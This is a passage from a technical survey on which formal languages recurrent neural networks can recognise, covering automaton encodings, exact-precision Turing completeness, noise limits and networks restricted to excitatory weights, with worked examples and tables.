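These resting values are fixed points, meaning that the update leaves them unchanged. The value ½ is a fixed point for every H. Near ½ the curve has slope H/4, so each step multiplies a small distance from ½ by H/4. If H is below 4, that distance shrinks and every starting value drifts to ½. If H is above 4, the distance grows until the flattening of the curve stops it, which creates one stable fixed point near 1 and another near 0.

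In exact arithmetic, the output of the high neuron with H = 3 never reaches ½, so comparing it with ½ would give the right answer after any number of zeros. But after a hundred zeros, the output differs from ½ by only about 10⁻¹³. Carrasco and colleagues saw this effect in their simulations of two-state machines, where the smallest H that worked kept falling as they computed with more digits.

An automaton that merges states needs a larger H. Let χ be the largest number of states that one symbol sends to the same state. A neuron that should stay low can then receive small leaks from χ low neurons at once. With H = 6 and χ = 10, ten neurons at 0.047 lift their common target to 0.46, and ten neurons at that level would switch it fully on. To rule this out, Carrasco and colleagues choose an upper limit ε₀ for low values and a lower limit ε₁ for high ones, and require

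g(H(χε₀ − ½)) ≤ ε₀ and g(H(ε₁ − ½)) ≥ ε₁.

The first condition keeps low values low even if every leak is as large as the limit allows. The second keeps a high value high when only one neuron, at the limit, sustains it. The output neuron must meet the same conditions, with χ counting the states from which one symbol leads to acceptance.

For parity, χ is 1 because a permutation never sends two states to the same state, and any H above 4 is enough. For the flip-flop, χ is 2 because *set* sends both states to *high*, and the conditions require an H of about 7.18. Counting therefore does not need stronger weights than storing in this kind of network.

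### Encodings without negative weights, and without biases

Carrasco and colleagues gave several encodings, and their proof covers any activation function that is continuous, bounded, positive and strictly increasing, whereas Omlin and Giles had analysed the fixed points of the logistic function. The first encoding follows the recipe above but uses 0 wherever Omlin and Giles use −H, so all its weights are zero or positive and only the biases are negative. A negative bias is equivalent to a positive threshold. Like Minsky's networks, smooth networks therefore need no inhibition if the input code is one-hot.

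The second encoding has no biases. Each weight is +H if the transition exists and −H if it does not, so inhibition replaces the threshold. The conditions depend on the number of states rather than χ, and they allow weights less than half as large.

| n | Smallest H, weights 0 and +H with biases, χ = n | Smallest H, weights −H and +H without biases, n states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.18 | just above 2 |
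| 3 | 8.36 | 3.11 |
| 4 | 9.14 | 3.59 |
| 7 | 10.58 | 4.39 |
| 10 | 11.47 | 4.86 |

In both columns H grows more and more slowly. Inhibition makes a smaller H possible.

The neurons do not need to multiply activities either. For ordinary networks, whose neurons only add up their inputs, Carrasco and colleagues used Minsky's network with smooth neurons, weights of H and biases of −3H/2.

To see how much larger than necessary these values of H are, the same group encoded randomly generated machines and searched for the smallest H that worked. They ran all strings of up to 20 symbols and then 200 random strings of 2,000 symbols, and the longer strings raised the required H by at most 0.02. On average, roughly half the theoretical H was enough when an output only had to fall on the correct side of ½. Many machines needed almost the full amount to keep every value within its limits, and some needed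 all of it. These were machines with a state that some symbol leaves unchanged, because repeating that symbol brings the high neuron to a fixed point exactly at the limit ε₁.

Omlin and Giles had similarly reported, in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, that nearly the same H worked for random automata of 10, 100 and 1,000 states, although their theory allows for extreme cases in which the weights must grow with the size of the automaton.

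A network does not always need one neuron for each state of a deterministic automaton. In 1999, Carrasco, Oncina and Forcada showed in *Efficient encodings of finite automata in discrete-time recurrent neural networks* that the encoding with weights 0 and +H also works for nondeterministic automata. Several neurons are then high at once, and a nondeterministic automaton with m states takes m + 1 neurons, however large the equivalent deterministic automaton is.

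### Stability and learning pull in opposite directions

All these networks show that suitable weights exist, but they also suggest why training has trouble finding them. Near its upper fixed point, the parity network with H = 6 multiplies any small disturbance by 0.39 at each step, which makes it stable. Gradient descent relies on the effect of an early state on a late error, and that effect shrinks by the same factor at each step. After twenty steps, less than a hundred-millionth of it remains. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed this problem, now known as the vanishing gradient, in 1994.

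Forcada and Carrasco suggest that stable behaviour may be hard to learn partly because stable networks have tiny gradients. These gradients are also why their group at Alicante looked for the smallest safe H. The group wanted to write partial knowledge of an automaton into a network and then train it further, which does not work if the neurons start out saturated, on the flat parts of their curves.

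### What exact numbers add

The automaton networks use only whether each value is high or low. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof that recurrent networks are Turing-complete relies on the remaining digits of each value. The neurons in the proof are saturated-linear, so each outputs its input sum, cut off at 0 and 1. One such neuron can hold a stack, a memory in which only the most recently added item is accessible.

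The trick is to write the stack as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. The stack 101, with its top on the left, becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. Each stack operation is then a sum that saturated-linear neurons can compute:

- To push a bit b onto a stack with value q, compute q/4 + (2b + 1)/4. Pushing a 0 onto 0.859375 gives 0.46484375.
- To read the top bit, compute 4q − 2 and cut it off at 0 and 1. The result is exactly 0 or 1, because no stack has a value between ½ and ¾.
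- To remove the top bit b, compute 4q − 2b − 1, which brings back 0.859375.

Two stacks can serve as a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the reading head, and a finite automaton made of other neurons controls them.

Every weight in this network is a rational number. According to *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (Šíma, 2021), networks with arbitrary real weights can compute more than Turing machines can. The infinitely many digits of a real weight can store answers that no algorithm could compute, and given exponential time, such networks can compute any input–output mapping.

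Integer weights, by contrast, limit saturated-linear networks to the regular languages. If every neuron starts at 0 or 1 and every weight and bias is an integer, each sum is an integer, and cutting it off at 0 and 1 leaves 0 or 1 again. The neurons then act as threshold units, and networks of threshold units recognise exactly the regular languages.

Šíma studied the intermediate cases by adding analogue neurons, which can take any value from 0 to 1, one at a time to a network of threshold units. *Subrecursive Neural Networks* (Šíma, 2019) gives an example with a single analogue neuron. On reading a bit x, the neuron replaces its value y with y/3 + 2x/3, and a threshold unit checks whether the result is at least ½. On the string 1100, the value runs through 2/3, 8/9, 8/27 and 8/81. The example shows that infinitely many states do not by themselves take a network beyond the regular languages.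 Over all strings, y can take infinitely many values, but the result of the check depends only on the latest bit, since y is at least 2/3 after a 1 and below 1/3 after a 0.

More generally, Šíma proved that a network with one analogue neuron and rational weights recognises a regular language whenever that neuron's self-connection has weight 1/n for a whole number n above 1. The neuron's value then encodes the input as the digits of a number in base n. With some other rational weights the base is not a whole number, and whether the value exceeds a threshold can depend on digits arbitrarily far back, in a pattern that never repeats. Some of the resulting languages are not even context-free. The context-free class includes the language of correctly nested brackets of any depth.

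A network with one analogue neuron still cannot recognise some simple languages, such as the strings of n zeros followed by n ones, even with real weights. Šíma's 2021 paper extends this result to every non-regular language that a deterministic automaton with one stack can recognise, provided the network has only a bounded time for each symbol. Two analogue neurons with rational weights can recognise all of these languages, and three match a Turing machine.

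Šíma accepts that a fixed limit on precision would reduce all these networks to finite automata, but sees nothing suspicious in unlimited precision, since a Turing machine's tape is unlimited too. This is fair as mathematics, but the two idealisations differ physically. A longer tape only needs more cells of the same quality, whereas each further symbol on a neuron's stack needs a signal four times as precise. An error in the stored value grows fourfold each time the network removes a symbol, so reaching the twentieth symbol down takes an accuracy of about one part in 10¹², and reaching the fortieth takes about one part in 10²⁴.

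### Bounded noise leaves the regular languages

In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, Casey (1996) proved a theorem about networks that compute an automaton robustly, meaning that they stay correct when noise of limited size disturbs their state at every step. Such a network must have a separate region of state space for each state of the minimal automaton, and each region must have a non-empty interior.

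The theorem holds because, for any two states of a minimal automaton, some continuation of the input is accepted from one and rejected from the other. If noise could bring the network to the same point from both states, the network would produce the same output for that continuation in both cases, and one output would be wrong. The theorem applies to trained networks as well as constructed ones, since it doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained.

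In the parity network with H = 6, a neuron above 0.72 moves to a value above 0.788. Noise can therefore shift every neuron by up to 0.069 at every step, even in the worst direction, and the states still stay apart forever. With H = 12, the tolerance rises to 0.217.

Casey also concluded that a noisy network of finite size can do no more than finite-state computation. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, pointed out that the proof wrongly assumed a bounded space has room for only finitely many separate regions. Infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Casey (1998) corrected the proof in *Correction to Proof*. The conclusion is plausible because noise of a fixed size sets a minimum size for the regions. If noise can shift each of three neurons by anything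 up to 0.1, every region must contain a cube with sides of at least 0.1, and the state space has room for at most 1,000 of those.

Casey required the output to be right every time. No network can meet this requirement under Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve and has no maximum size, because any state can occur after any input. Maass and Orponen therefore required only that the network be right with a probability at least some fixed amount above ½. They proved that under almost any smooth noise, however weak, the network can recognise only regular languages, even with unlimited computing time and arbitrary real weights.

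Their proof tracks the probability distribution over the network's states instead of any single state. If two input strings lead to nearly the same distribution, the network accepts both or rejects both, whatever input follows. Smooth noise blurs the distributions so much that each one is close to a member of some finite set, and the members of that set can act as the states of an automaton.

They also showed that for every regular language there is a noise level below which some network recognises it without error. The kind of noise matters as well as its size. Noise that moves a value x very close to −x shifts it a long way, but appears to do less harm than noise that scatters it over a moderately wide interval around x, because it preserves more of the information.

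### Gaussian noise leaves much less

Sontag, who had helped to prove that exact networks are Turing-complete, also helped to show how little survives Gaussian noise. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, whose journal version appeared in 1999, consider noise that can carry the network from any state to any part of some fixed region in a single step, however improbable the longer jumps may be. They proved that such a network can recognise a language L over an alphabet U if and only if

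L = E₁ ∪ U*E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are finite sets of strings.

A string belongs to L if it is on the finite list E₁ or if it ends with a string from the finite list E₂. Michael Rabin had called languages of this form definite in 1963, when he showed that finite automata with random transitions recognise exactly these languages if every transition has a positive probability. Whether a long string belongs to a definite language depends only on a fixed number of its final symbols, so "ends with 0" is definite but "begins with 0" is not.

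Because the noise can reach the same region from any state, the proof can split each step into two cases. With some constant probability c, the next state comes from a distribution that does not depend on the current state, and with probability 1 − c it comes from one that does. The first case erases every trace of the earlier input, and the chance that it has not occurred in r steps is (1 − c)ʳ. If the network has to be right with probability ½ + ε, and r is large enough that (1 − c)ʳ < 2ε, then symbols more than r steps back cannot affect whether a string belongs to the language.

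If c is 0.01 and the network has to be right 90% of the time, only the last 23 symbols can matter. If c is one in a million, about the last 223,000 can. The theorem excludes a network that works on strings of all lengths, but a designer can make c very small by keeping the noise weak compared with the distance between states, and the network may then work on every string it will ever receive.

No choice of weights or signs avoids this loss. The networks can no longer recognise parity, where changing the first bit of a string changes the answer, or the flip-flop, where any number of *read* commands may follow a *set*. The definite languages are therefore a small part even of the star-free ones.

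To recognise a definite language, the network passes the last few symbols along a chain of neurons and computes the answer from them without loops. Multiplying all the weights and thresholds by a large enough factor makes the probability of an error at any neuron as small as desired. Because the network has no loops, each symbol passes through a limited number of neurons, so errors cannot accumulate.

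### Saturated networks and the choice of yardstick

William Merrill's *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) shows, without assuming any noise, that saturated simple recurrent networks recognise exactly the regular languages. To saturate a network, Merrill multiplies all its weights by a factor that grows without limit, which turns every smooth curve into a step, and then examines which strings the network accepts in the limit.

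The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design that was for years the usual choice for language, differs in having memory cells whose values can rise or fall by one at each step without an upper limit. Even a saturated LSTM can therefore count zeros and ones and check whether there are equally many. With a fixed number of bits per cell, it too can recognise only regular languages.

Saturation is an idealisation, and a network can behave worse than its saturated version. The parity network with H = 3 becomes a perfect parity automaton when its weights grow without limit, but with its actual weights the two states gradually move closer together.

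Regular languages are a suitable benchmark for physical networks. A network with fixed precision or bounded noise can recognise nothing beyond them, and the constructions from Minsky to Carrasco and colleagues show how to recognise every regular language under fixed precision or sufficiently small noise. So if restricting the signs of the weights prevents a network from recognising some regular language, the cause is the restriction and not the finiteness of the machine.

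The class of regular languages is a coarse yardstick. Balanced brackets nested up to a million deep form a regular language and brackets nested to unlimited depth do not, but no one will ever type a string that tells them apart. In practice, the number of neurons often matters more than the language class. The definite languages would take fuller account of Gaussian noise, but they include neither the flip-flop nor parity, so they can't show the difference between these two that restrictions on the signs of weights reveal.

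## 2015: what a network with only excitatory connections can recognise

Minsky's network can simulate any finite automaton without negative weights, but it relies on an input code that activates exactly one neuron per symbol. In 2015 Ameloot and Van den Bussche asked what a network without negative weights can recognise when any number of input neurons may be active at once. Such a network cannot check that an input neuron is silent, so it can recognise only patterns that are still present when more input neurons are active. Ameloot and Van den Bussche used regular languages to define exactly these patterns, and proved that such a network can recognise every one of them if its answer may come one step late.

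### The model and its biological motive

A positive network has input neurons, output neurons and auxiliary neurons, which serve as its working memory. Input neurons can connect to auxiliary and output neurons. Auxiliary neurons can connect to output neurons and to one another, but not to themselves. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, where 0 means no connection, and every neuron has threshold 1. All neurons are silent at the start.

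Some of these choices are only for convenience. For example, output neurons have no outgoing connections, but a designer can add an auxiliary neuron with the same incoming weights to pass the signal on. The weights are large by biological standards. A single connection of weight 1 can activate a neuron, whereas in the brain one connection usually contributes much less than the threshold. Ameloot and Van den Bussche interpret a large weight as a group of neurons that fire together.

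This design draws on a model of the neocortex that Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin proposed in 2004. The model consists of interconnected winner-take-all circuits, in which only a few neurons are active at any time. The excitatory neurons in such a circuit excite each other directly but inhibit each other only through a separate layer, which positive networks leave out.

A second motive is the idea that neural networks in some sense represent grammars, or rules for forming sequences. In a 1967 experiment by Arthur Reber, people memorised sentences from an artificial grammar better than random ones. They could usually tell whether a sentence was grammatical, but they could not state the rules. In simulations from 2014, David Kappel, Bernhard Nessler and Wolfgang Maass showed example sequences to winner-take-all circuits. The circuits learned the hidden Markov models that generated the sequences,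 which are automata whose transitions and symbols have probabilities. Groups of neurons came to represent the states of these automata. In Ameloot and Van den Bussche's model, each output neuron represents one grammar and becomes active when the latest input fits that grammar. The model has no noise and no learning, so its theorems show what excitatory wiring could do, but not whether a brain works this way.

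### Patterns embedded in other activity

An input symbol is the set of input neurons that are active at one step, and ∅ means that none are active. A string α embeds a string β of length n if each symbol of β is a subset of the corresponding symbol among the last n symbols of α. For example, the string ({c}, {a,b}, {b}, {a,c}) embeds ({a}, ∅, {c}), because {a} is a subset of {a,b}, ∅ of {b}, and {c} of {a,c}. It does not embed ({a}, {c}), because its second-to-last symbol, {b}, does not contain a.

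The timing therefore has to match exactly, but additional active neurons don't prevent a match. The symbol ∅ means something different in a pattern than in an input. In a pattern, it matches any symbol, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

Ameloot and Van den Bussche call a language founded if every string in it begins with a non-empty symbol. The language {a}∅*{c} is founded, but ∅*{c}, which includes the string (∅, {c}), is not. The condition is needed because an inactive network stays inactive without input, so an output neuron can become active only after some input neuron has been active.

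A behaviour specifies which output neurons should be active after each non-empty input string. It is monotone-regular if every output neuron x has a founded regular language L(x) such that x is active after an input string exactly when that string embeds a member of L(x). If L(x) is {a}∅*{c}, then x is active whenever c is active and a was active at some earlier step. An output that should be active only when a is active and b is not does not fit the definition, because ({a,b}) embeds every pattern that ({a}) embeds.

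L(x) contains only the patterns, and embedding gives all the input strings that contain them. With ten input neurons there are 1,024 symbols, 512 of which contain a. An automaton that reads complete input strings needs a transition for each of those 512, but an automaton for L(x) needs only one, for {a}. This keeps the networks small, because their size depends on the number of symbols in the automaton's transitions.

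### Why more input never switches an output off

Suppose that, in two copies of the same positive network, every neuron active in the first is also active in the second, and the second receives at least the same active inputs at every step. Each neuron's input sum is then at least as large in the second copy as in the first, because the additional terms cannot be negative. Every neuron that reaches its threshold in the first copy therefore also reaches it in the second, and by induction this holds at every later step.

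Suppose the first copy reads a pattern β and the second reads a longer string α that embeds β. Some of the second copy's neurons may already be active when it reaches the part of α that matches β. The first copy starts with no active neurons, so the relation holds at that moment and from then on. Therefore, if x is active in the first copy after β, it is also active in the second after α.

The last step is to find a founded regular language of patterns for x. Like any network of threshold units, a positive network is a finite automaton, so the strings that activate x form a regular language. To make this language founded, Ameloot and Van den Bussche add a start state and a dead state, and the automaton enters the dead state if the first symbol is ∅. If x is active after some input string, the automaton accepts that string with any leading silence removed. Every positive network therefore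 has a monotone-regular behaviour.

This rules out the "heat" neuron in McCulloch and Pitts's illusion, which fires if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago. Additional activity in the cold receptor switches that neuron off.

Nothing in the argument depends on the absence of self-connections. If they were allowed with positive weights, every behaviour would still be monotone-regular.

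Measured by VC dimension, the sign restriction limits a single neuron very little. The VC dimension of a classifier is the largest number of points, in some arrangement, that it can divide into two classes in every possible way. Ameloot and Van den Bussche cite a 2008 result by Robert Legenstein and Wolfgang Maass, who found that a neuron with n real-valued inputs and only positive weights has VC dimension n, compared with n + 1 for weights of any sign. The VC dimension measures how many different classifications a neuron can make, so it does not show that a neuron with only positive weights cannot compute "a but not b".

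### From an automaton to a positive network

The converse, that a positive network exists for every monotone-regular behaviour, needs a construction. The construction starts by cleaning up a possibly nondeterministic automaton for L(x).

A state that some symbol leaves unchanged would require a neuron with a connection to itself. To avoid this, the construction adds a copy of each such state and makes the automaton alternate between the two, which at most doubles the number of states. It also removes unreachable states and any transition from the start state on ∅, since such a transition cannot lead to acceptance when the language is founded.

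The network then takes shape as follows.

1. Make an auxiliary neuron for each pair (q, S), where q is a state other than the start state and S is a symbol with which the automaton can enter q.
2. If the automaton can enter q from the start state by reading S, make (q, S) a trigger neuron, with a connection of weight 1/n from each of the n input neurons in S.
3. For every other pair (q, S), find its memory neurons. These are the auxiliary neurons for states from which S leads to q. Connect the memory neurons and the input neurons in S to (q, S), with the weights given below. If S is ∅, there are no input neurons to connect, and each memory neuron gets weight 1.
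4. Connect every auxiliary neuron for an accepting state to x with weight 1.

The start state has no neuron of its own. A trigger neuron becomes active whenever its symbol appears, whatever came before, so the network in effect begins a new match at every step and can find a pattern at the end of a longer input. If an accepting run returns to the start state partway through a string, the rest of the string also belongs to the language, and the network recognises this shorter pattern.

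### An "or" and an "and" in one neuron

A neuron from step 3 has to combine two conditions. It should become active if at least one of its m memory neurons was active and all of its n input neurons were. Minsky's neurons could use equal weights and threshold 2, because at most one memory neuron and one input neuron were ever active for each of them. Here several memory neurons can be active together, and with equal weights they could make up for a missing input neuron. Ameloot and Van den Bussche prevent this with unequal weights:

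weight from each memory neuron = 1/(nm + 1), weight from each input neuron = m/(nm + 1).

In units of 1/(nm + 1), each memory neuron contributes 1, each input neuron contributes m, and the threshold is nm + 1. If one input neuron is missing, the sum loses m units. Even if all the memory neurons contribute, they add only m units together, so the sum is one unit below the threshold.

| Active neurons | Sum in general | Sum for m = 2, n = 3 | Result |
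|---|---|---|---|
| All m memory neurons, all input neurons but one | (m + (n − 1)m)/(nm + 1) = nm/(nm + 1) | 2 × 1/7 + 2 × 2/7 = 6/7 | silent |
| One memory neuron, all n input neurons | (1 + nm)/(nm + 1) = 1 | 1/7 + 3 × 2/7 = 1 | active |
| No memory neuron, all n input neurons | nm/(nm + 1) | 3 × 2/7 = 6/7 | silent |

These cases cover all the others. If any input neuron is inactive, the sum is at most the value in the first row. If all the input neurons and at least one memory neuron are active, the sum is at least the value in the second row.

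The sum that should activate the neuron exceeds the largest sum that should not by 1/(nm + 1). No other weights make this gap larger if the second row's sum must be exactly 1. Suppose both other sums are at most 1 − g. Comparing the second row with the third shows that a memory neuron's weight must be at least g. Comparing it with the first shows that an input neuron's weight must be at least g plus the weights of the other m − 1 memory neurons, so at least mg. The second row's sum is therefore at least g + nmg. Since that sum is 1, g cannot exceed 1/(nm + 1).

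The margin becomes narrow when a neuron combines many alternatives. With 100 memory neurons and ten input neurons, it is 1/1,001, which would matter in a noisy network. Ameloot and Van den Bussche also describe a two-stage version with a wider margin. In the first stage, one neuron per symbol detects that all n of its input neurons are active, using weights of 1/n. In the second, the neuron for (q, S) receives this signal with weight m/(m + 1) and the signal from each of its memory neurons with weight 1/(m + 1). In the example, the margin rises to 1/10 in the first stage and 1/101 in the second, but the delay rises from one step to two.

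### A worked example

The paper's example has four input neurons, a, b, c and d, and three symbols, S₁ = {a,b,c}, S₂ = {b,c} and S₃ = {a,d}. Each pattern is S₁, then any number of S₂s, then S₃. The automaton moves from its start state to state 1 on S₁, alternates between states 1 and 2 on S₂, and moves from either state to the accepting state 3 on S₃. States 1 and 2 are twins of the kind described above, and with self-connections, a single state could replace them.

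| Neuron | Connections from input neurons | Connections from memory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, S₁), a trigger neuron | 1/3 each from a, b, c | none |
| (2, S₂) | 2/5 each from b, c | 1/5 each from (1, S₁), (1, S₂) |
| (1, S₂) | 1/3 each from b, c | 1/3 from (2, S₂) |
| (3, S₃) | 3/7 each from a, d | 1/7 each from (1, S₁), (1, S₂), (2, S₂) |
| Output x | none | 1 from (3, S₃) |

Suppose the network reads {a,b,c}, {b,c,d} and {a,d}, followed by silence. The next table gives each neuron's input sum at each step. A neuron becomes active when its sum reaches 1.

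| Symbol | (1, S₁) | (2, S₂) | (1, S₂) | (3, S₃) | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c} | **1** | 4/5 | 2/3 | 3/7 | 0 |
| {b,c,d} | 2/3 | **1** | 2/3 | 4/7 | 0 |
| {a,d} | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | **1** | 0 |
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The d in the second symbol is not part of the pattern. It raises the sum of (3, S₃) to 4/7, which is not enough to activate it. The output becomes active one step after the pattern is complete, whatever symbol is read during that step.

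If the second symbol were {a,b,c} instead, (1, S₁) and (2, S₂) would both become active, with (1, S₁) representing a pattern that begins at the second symbol and (2, S₂) one that began at the first. The network follows both possibilities at once, like the parallel run of a nondeterministic automaton.

The number of auxiliary neurons equals the number of state–symbol pairs in the cleaned automaton. Because this automaton may be nondeterministic, that number can be far smaller than the number of states in an equivalent deterministic automaton. To recognise strings whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a deterministic automaton needs 1,024 states, while the construction needs only ten auxiliary neurons. The construction gives each output neuron its own set of auxiliary neurons, although in the brain many outputs share the same pool.

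### Which patterns can do without the extra step

The delay arises because the output neuron responds to the auxiliary neurons for accepting states, which become active only after the last symbol. To remove the delay, the output neuron has to receive the last symbol directly.

This is possible if every string in L(x) ends in the same symbol S. The output neuron can then use the or-and weights on its connections from the input neurons in S and from the memory neurons for the states from which S leads to acceptance. In the example above, every pattern ends in S₃, so the output neuron can take over the connections of (3, S₃), with the same weights of 3/7 and 1/7, which makes (3, S₃) unnecessary. The output neuron then becomes active as soon as the network has read the third symbol. The patterns in this language can be arbitrarily long, so zero delay is not limited to short patterns.

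Patterns that end in different symbols can interfere with each other. Let P and Q be two symbols with no neuron in common and at least two neurons each, and let L(x) contain only the one-symbol strings (P) and (Q). When the first symbol arrives, all auxiliary neurons are silent, so only the direct connections from the input neurons can activate x. The weights from P must therefore sum to at least 1, and so must the weights from Q. Let y be any neuron in P and z any neuron in Q.

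- If the weights of y and z sum to at least 1, the symbol {y,z} activates x. This is an error, because {y,z} contains neither all of P nor all of Q.
- If they sum to less than 1, take the symbol that consists of all the neurons in P and Q except y and z. Its weights sum to more than 2 − 1 = 1, so it activates x. This is also an error, because y is missing from P and z from Q.

For example, let P be {a,b} and Q be {c,d}. If all four weights are ½, the symbol {a,c} wrongly activates x. Lowering the weights of a and c to 0.4 prevents this, but then b and d need weights of at least 0.6 each, so {b,d} activates x instead.

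Neither case uses the fact that the weights are positive, so inhibition would not remove the delay. The difficulty is that one threshold unit has to compute "a and b, or c and d". *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018) includes this among the functions that no threshold unit can compute, whatever the signs of its weights. The paper also restates a general criterion called asummability, by which a threshold unit can compute a function unless there are two equally long lists, one of inputs that should activate the unit and one of inputs that should not, such that each input neuron appears as often in one list as in the other. Here {a,b} and {c,d} should activate the unit, {a,c} and {b,d} should not, and each neuron appears once in each list.

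By this criterion, a positive network can recognise patterns that each consist of a single symbol without delay exactly when the rule "the latest symbol contains one of the patterns" is asummable. Forbidding negative weights does not change this, because the rule stays true when more neurons are active. If a threshold unit computes the rule with a negative weight from some neuron, that neuron cannot affect the result, and the designer can set its weight to zero.

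In an example from Ameloot and Van den Bussche, the patterns {a,b} and {b,c} can be recognised without delay using a weight of 2/3 from b and 1/3 each from a and c, since {a,c} reaches only 2/3. The two patterns are different symbols, so ending in the same symbol is sufficient but not necessary for zero delay. The patterns {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c} also need no delay, with a weight of ½ from each neuron.

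An older result, which Lozin and colleagues cite and generalise, clarifies the difference between these examples. When a rule's formula mentions each neuron only once, a threshold unit can compute the rule if and only if the formula can be written in a nested form that adds one neuron at a time. "b and (a or c)" has this form, but "(a and b) or (c and d)" does not, because it joins two pairs.

Patterns of two symbols can interfere even when each symbol is a single neuron. Suppose x should be active only when b follows a or d follows c. Let A and C be the auxiliary neurons' contributions to x's input sum after a and after c, and let B and D be the weights from b and d. Then A + B and C + D must both be at least 1, while A + D and C + B must both be below 1. This is impossible because the first two sums would total at least 2 and the last two less than 2, but both totals are A + B + C + D.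 Parity with zero delay fails for a similar reason, and the signs of the weights again make no difference.

The network therefore needs the extra step to collect the answer in a single threshold unit. Šíma and Wiedermann's networks, which have inhibition, also answer one step late. Ameloot and Van den Bussche left open an exact characterisation of zero delay for patterns longer than one symbol. They suggested looking for unequal weights like those in the example with {a,b} and {b,c}. Whether such weights exist might depend on the structure of the automaton.

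### Monotone languages and descriptions without negation

By February 2026, the citation database Scopus listed only nine publications that cite Ameloot and Van den Bussche. Logicians have studied the same kind of monotonicity for other reasons. Moreau (2024), in *Positive and monotone fragments of FO and LTL*, considers strings whose symbols are sets, and calls a language monotone if adding elements to the symbols of a string never takes the string out of the language. The languages that positive networks recognise satisfy a stronger condition, because adding symbols at the beginning of a string never takes it out of the language either. Under this input code, positive networks therefore cannot recognise a language that is not monotone.

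The test is easy if the language is given as a deterministic automaton. We run two copies of the automaton side by side, always giving the second copy a symbol that contains the first copy's symbol. The language is monotone unless the pair can reach a point where the first copy accepts and the second rejects. An automaton with 1,000 states has a million pairs to search. For a nondeterministic automaton, the search may have to consider sets of states instead of single states. Denis Kuperberg showed that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, and all known methods can take exponential time.

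Forbidding negation in logical formulas is similar to forbidding negative weights in a network. A formula without negated statements about which elements a symbol contains always defines a monotone language, but the converse can fail. First-order logic, whose variables range over positions in the string, defines exactly the star-free languages. Kuperberg found a monotone language that first-order logic can define only with negation, and Moreau found another whose symbols have only one possible element, which corresponds to a single input neuron. *Positive First-order Logic on Words and Graphs* (2022) points to a similar gap for circuits of fixed depth, where some monotone functions have small circuits with negation but no small ones without it.

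Positive networks have no such gap. If a network with inhibition has a monotone-regular behaviour, some positive network has the same behaviour with a delay of one step. The positive network may need more neurons, and Ameloot and Van den Bussche left open how many. They suggested starting from the lower bounds that Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana proved in 1987 for circuits made only of *and* and *or* gates.

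They also asked what would happen if inhibition returned in a biologically plausible form, with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. One answer comes from a later brain model, described by Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala (2023) in *Computation with Sequences of Assemblies in a Model of the Brain*. The model has areas of excitatory neurons with random connections. The connection weights are never negative, and they grow when one neuron fires right after another. Inhibition enters in two ways: in each area only the k neurons with the largest input sums fire, and interneurons can silence a whole area or release it. Dabagia and colleagues showed that this model can simulate any finite automaton and can learn one from repeated presentations of its transitions. The transitions are stored in the excitatory weights, and inhibition only controls which neurons and areas may fire.

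## What inhibition adds, and how the input code can replace it

How much a positive network loses by being unable to detect silence depends on the input code.

A positive network cannot recognise parity if its single input neuron is active for 1 and silent for 0. An "odd" output should be active when the number of ones so far is odd, so it must be active after 01. The string 11 gives the same input activity as 01, plus extra activity at the first step. Extra activity never switches a neuron off in a positive network, so the output is also active after 11, when it should be silent. A longer delay doesn't help, because the same symbols can follow both strings, and every neuron active in the run that began with 01 is also active in the run that began with 11. An "even" output also fails, because it should be active after 11 but silent after 111, which ends in 11 and therefore contains all its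 input activity.

A flip-flop never counts, yet a positive network cannot implement one if *set* and *reset* each have their own input neuron and silence stands for *read*. The output must be active after *set* followed by *read*. Replacing *read* with *reset* only adds activity, so the output stays active when it should switch off.

Some positive networks can count. Let two neurons p and q excite each other with weight 1, and let the input neuron excite p. After a single 1 followed only by 0s, p and q are active on alternate steps. With any input, p is active if a 1 arrived an even number of steps before the latest symbol, counting zero as even. An automaton for this behaviour has to count modulo two, so the division between positive and other networks does not coincide with the division between star-free and counting languages.

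### A code in which no symbol contains another

Two things prevent a network without inhibition from recognising parity. The activity for 1 contains the activity for 0, and a string can end in a shorter string that needs a different answer. A one-hot code removes the first problem, since neither symbol's activity contains the other's. A start marker, which is an extra input neuron active only with the first symbol, removes the second.

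With both changes, no legal input embeds a different one. A pattern that begins with the marker can only match an input from its first symbol, so the two have the same length. At each later step, each has one active symbol neuron, and they match only if it is the same neuron. The construction of Ameloot and Van den Bussche activates an output exactly when the input embeds a string of the chosen language, which now means exactly when the input is itself such a string. A positive network can therefore recognise every regular language with a delay of one step, except that it cannot indicate whether the empty string belongs to the language, because it needs some input before it can respond.

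The argument works for any input code, one-hot or not, in which no symbol's set of active neurons contains another's. This holds, for example, when every symbol activates a different set of the same size. Ten neurons with five active at a time can encode 252 symbols, compared with ten for a one-hot code. The condition is also necessary, because if the set for symbol B contains the set for symbol A, no positive network can accept the one-symbol string A and reject B.

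The parity automaton starts in neither *even* nor *odd*, and the first symbol takes it to one of them. A later 0 leaves the state unchanged, so each state needs a twin (*even′* and *odd′*), as in the 2015 construction. In the table, s0 and s1 stand for a first 0 and a first 1 with the marker, and every threshold is 1.

| Neuron | Connections from input neurons | Connections from other neurons |
|---|---|---|
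| (even, s0) | 1/2 each from *start*, 0 | none |
| (odd, s1) | 1/2 each from *start*, 1 | none |
| (even′, 0) | 3/4 from 0 | 1/4 each from (even, s0), (even, 0), (even, 1) |
| (even, 0) | 1/2 from 0 | 1/2 from (even′, 0) |
| (even, 1) | 4/5 from 1 | 1/5 each from (odd, s1), (odd, 0), (odd, 1), (odd′, 0) |
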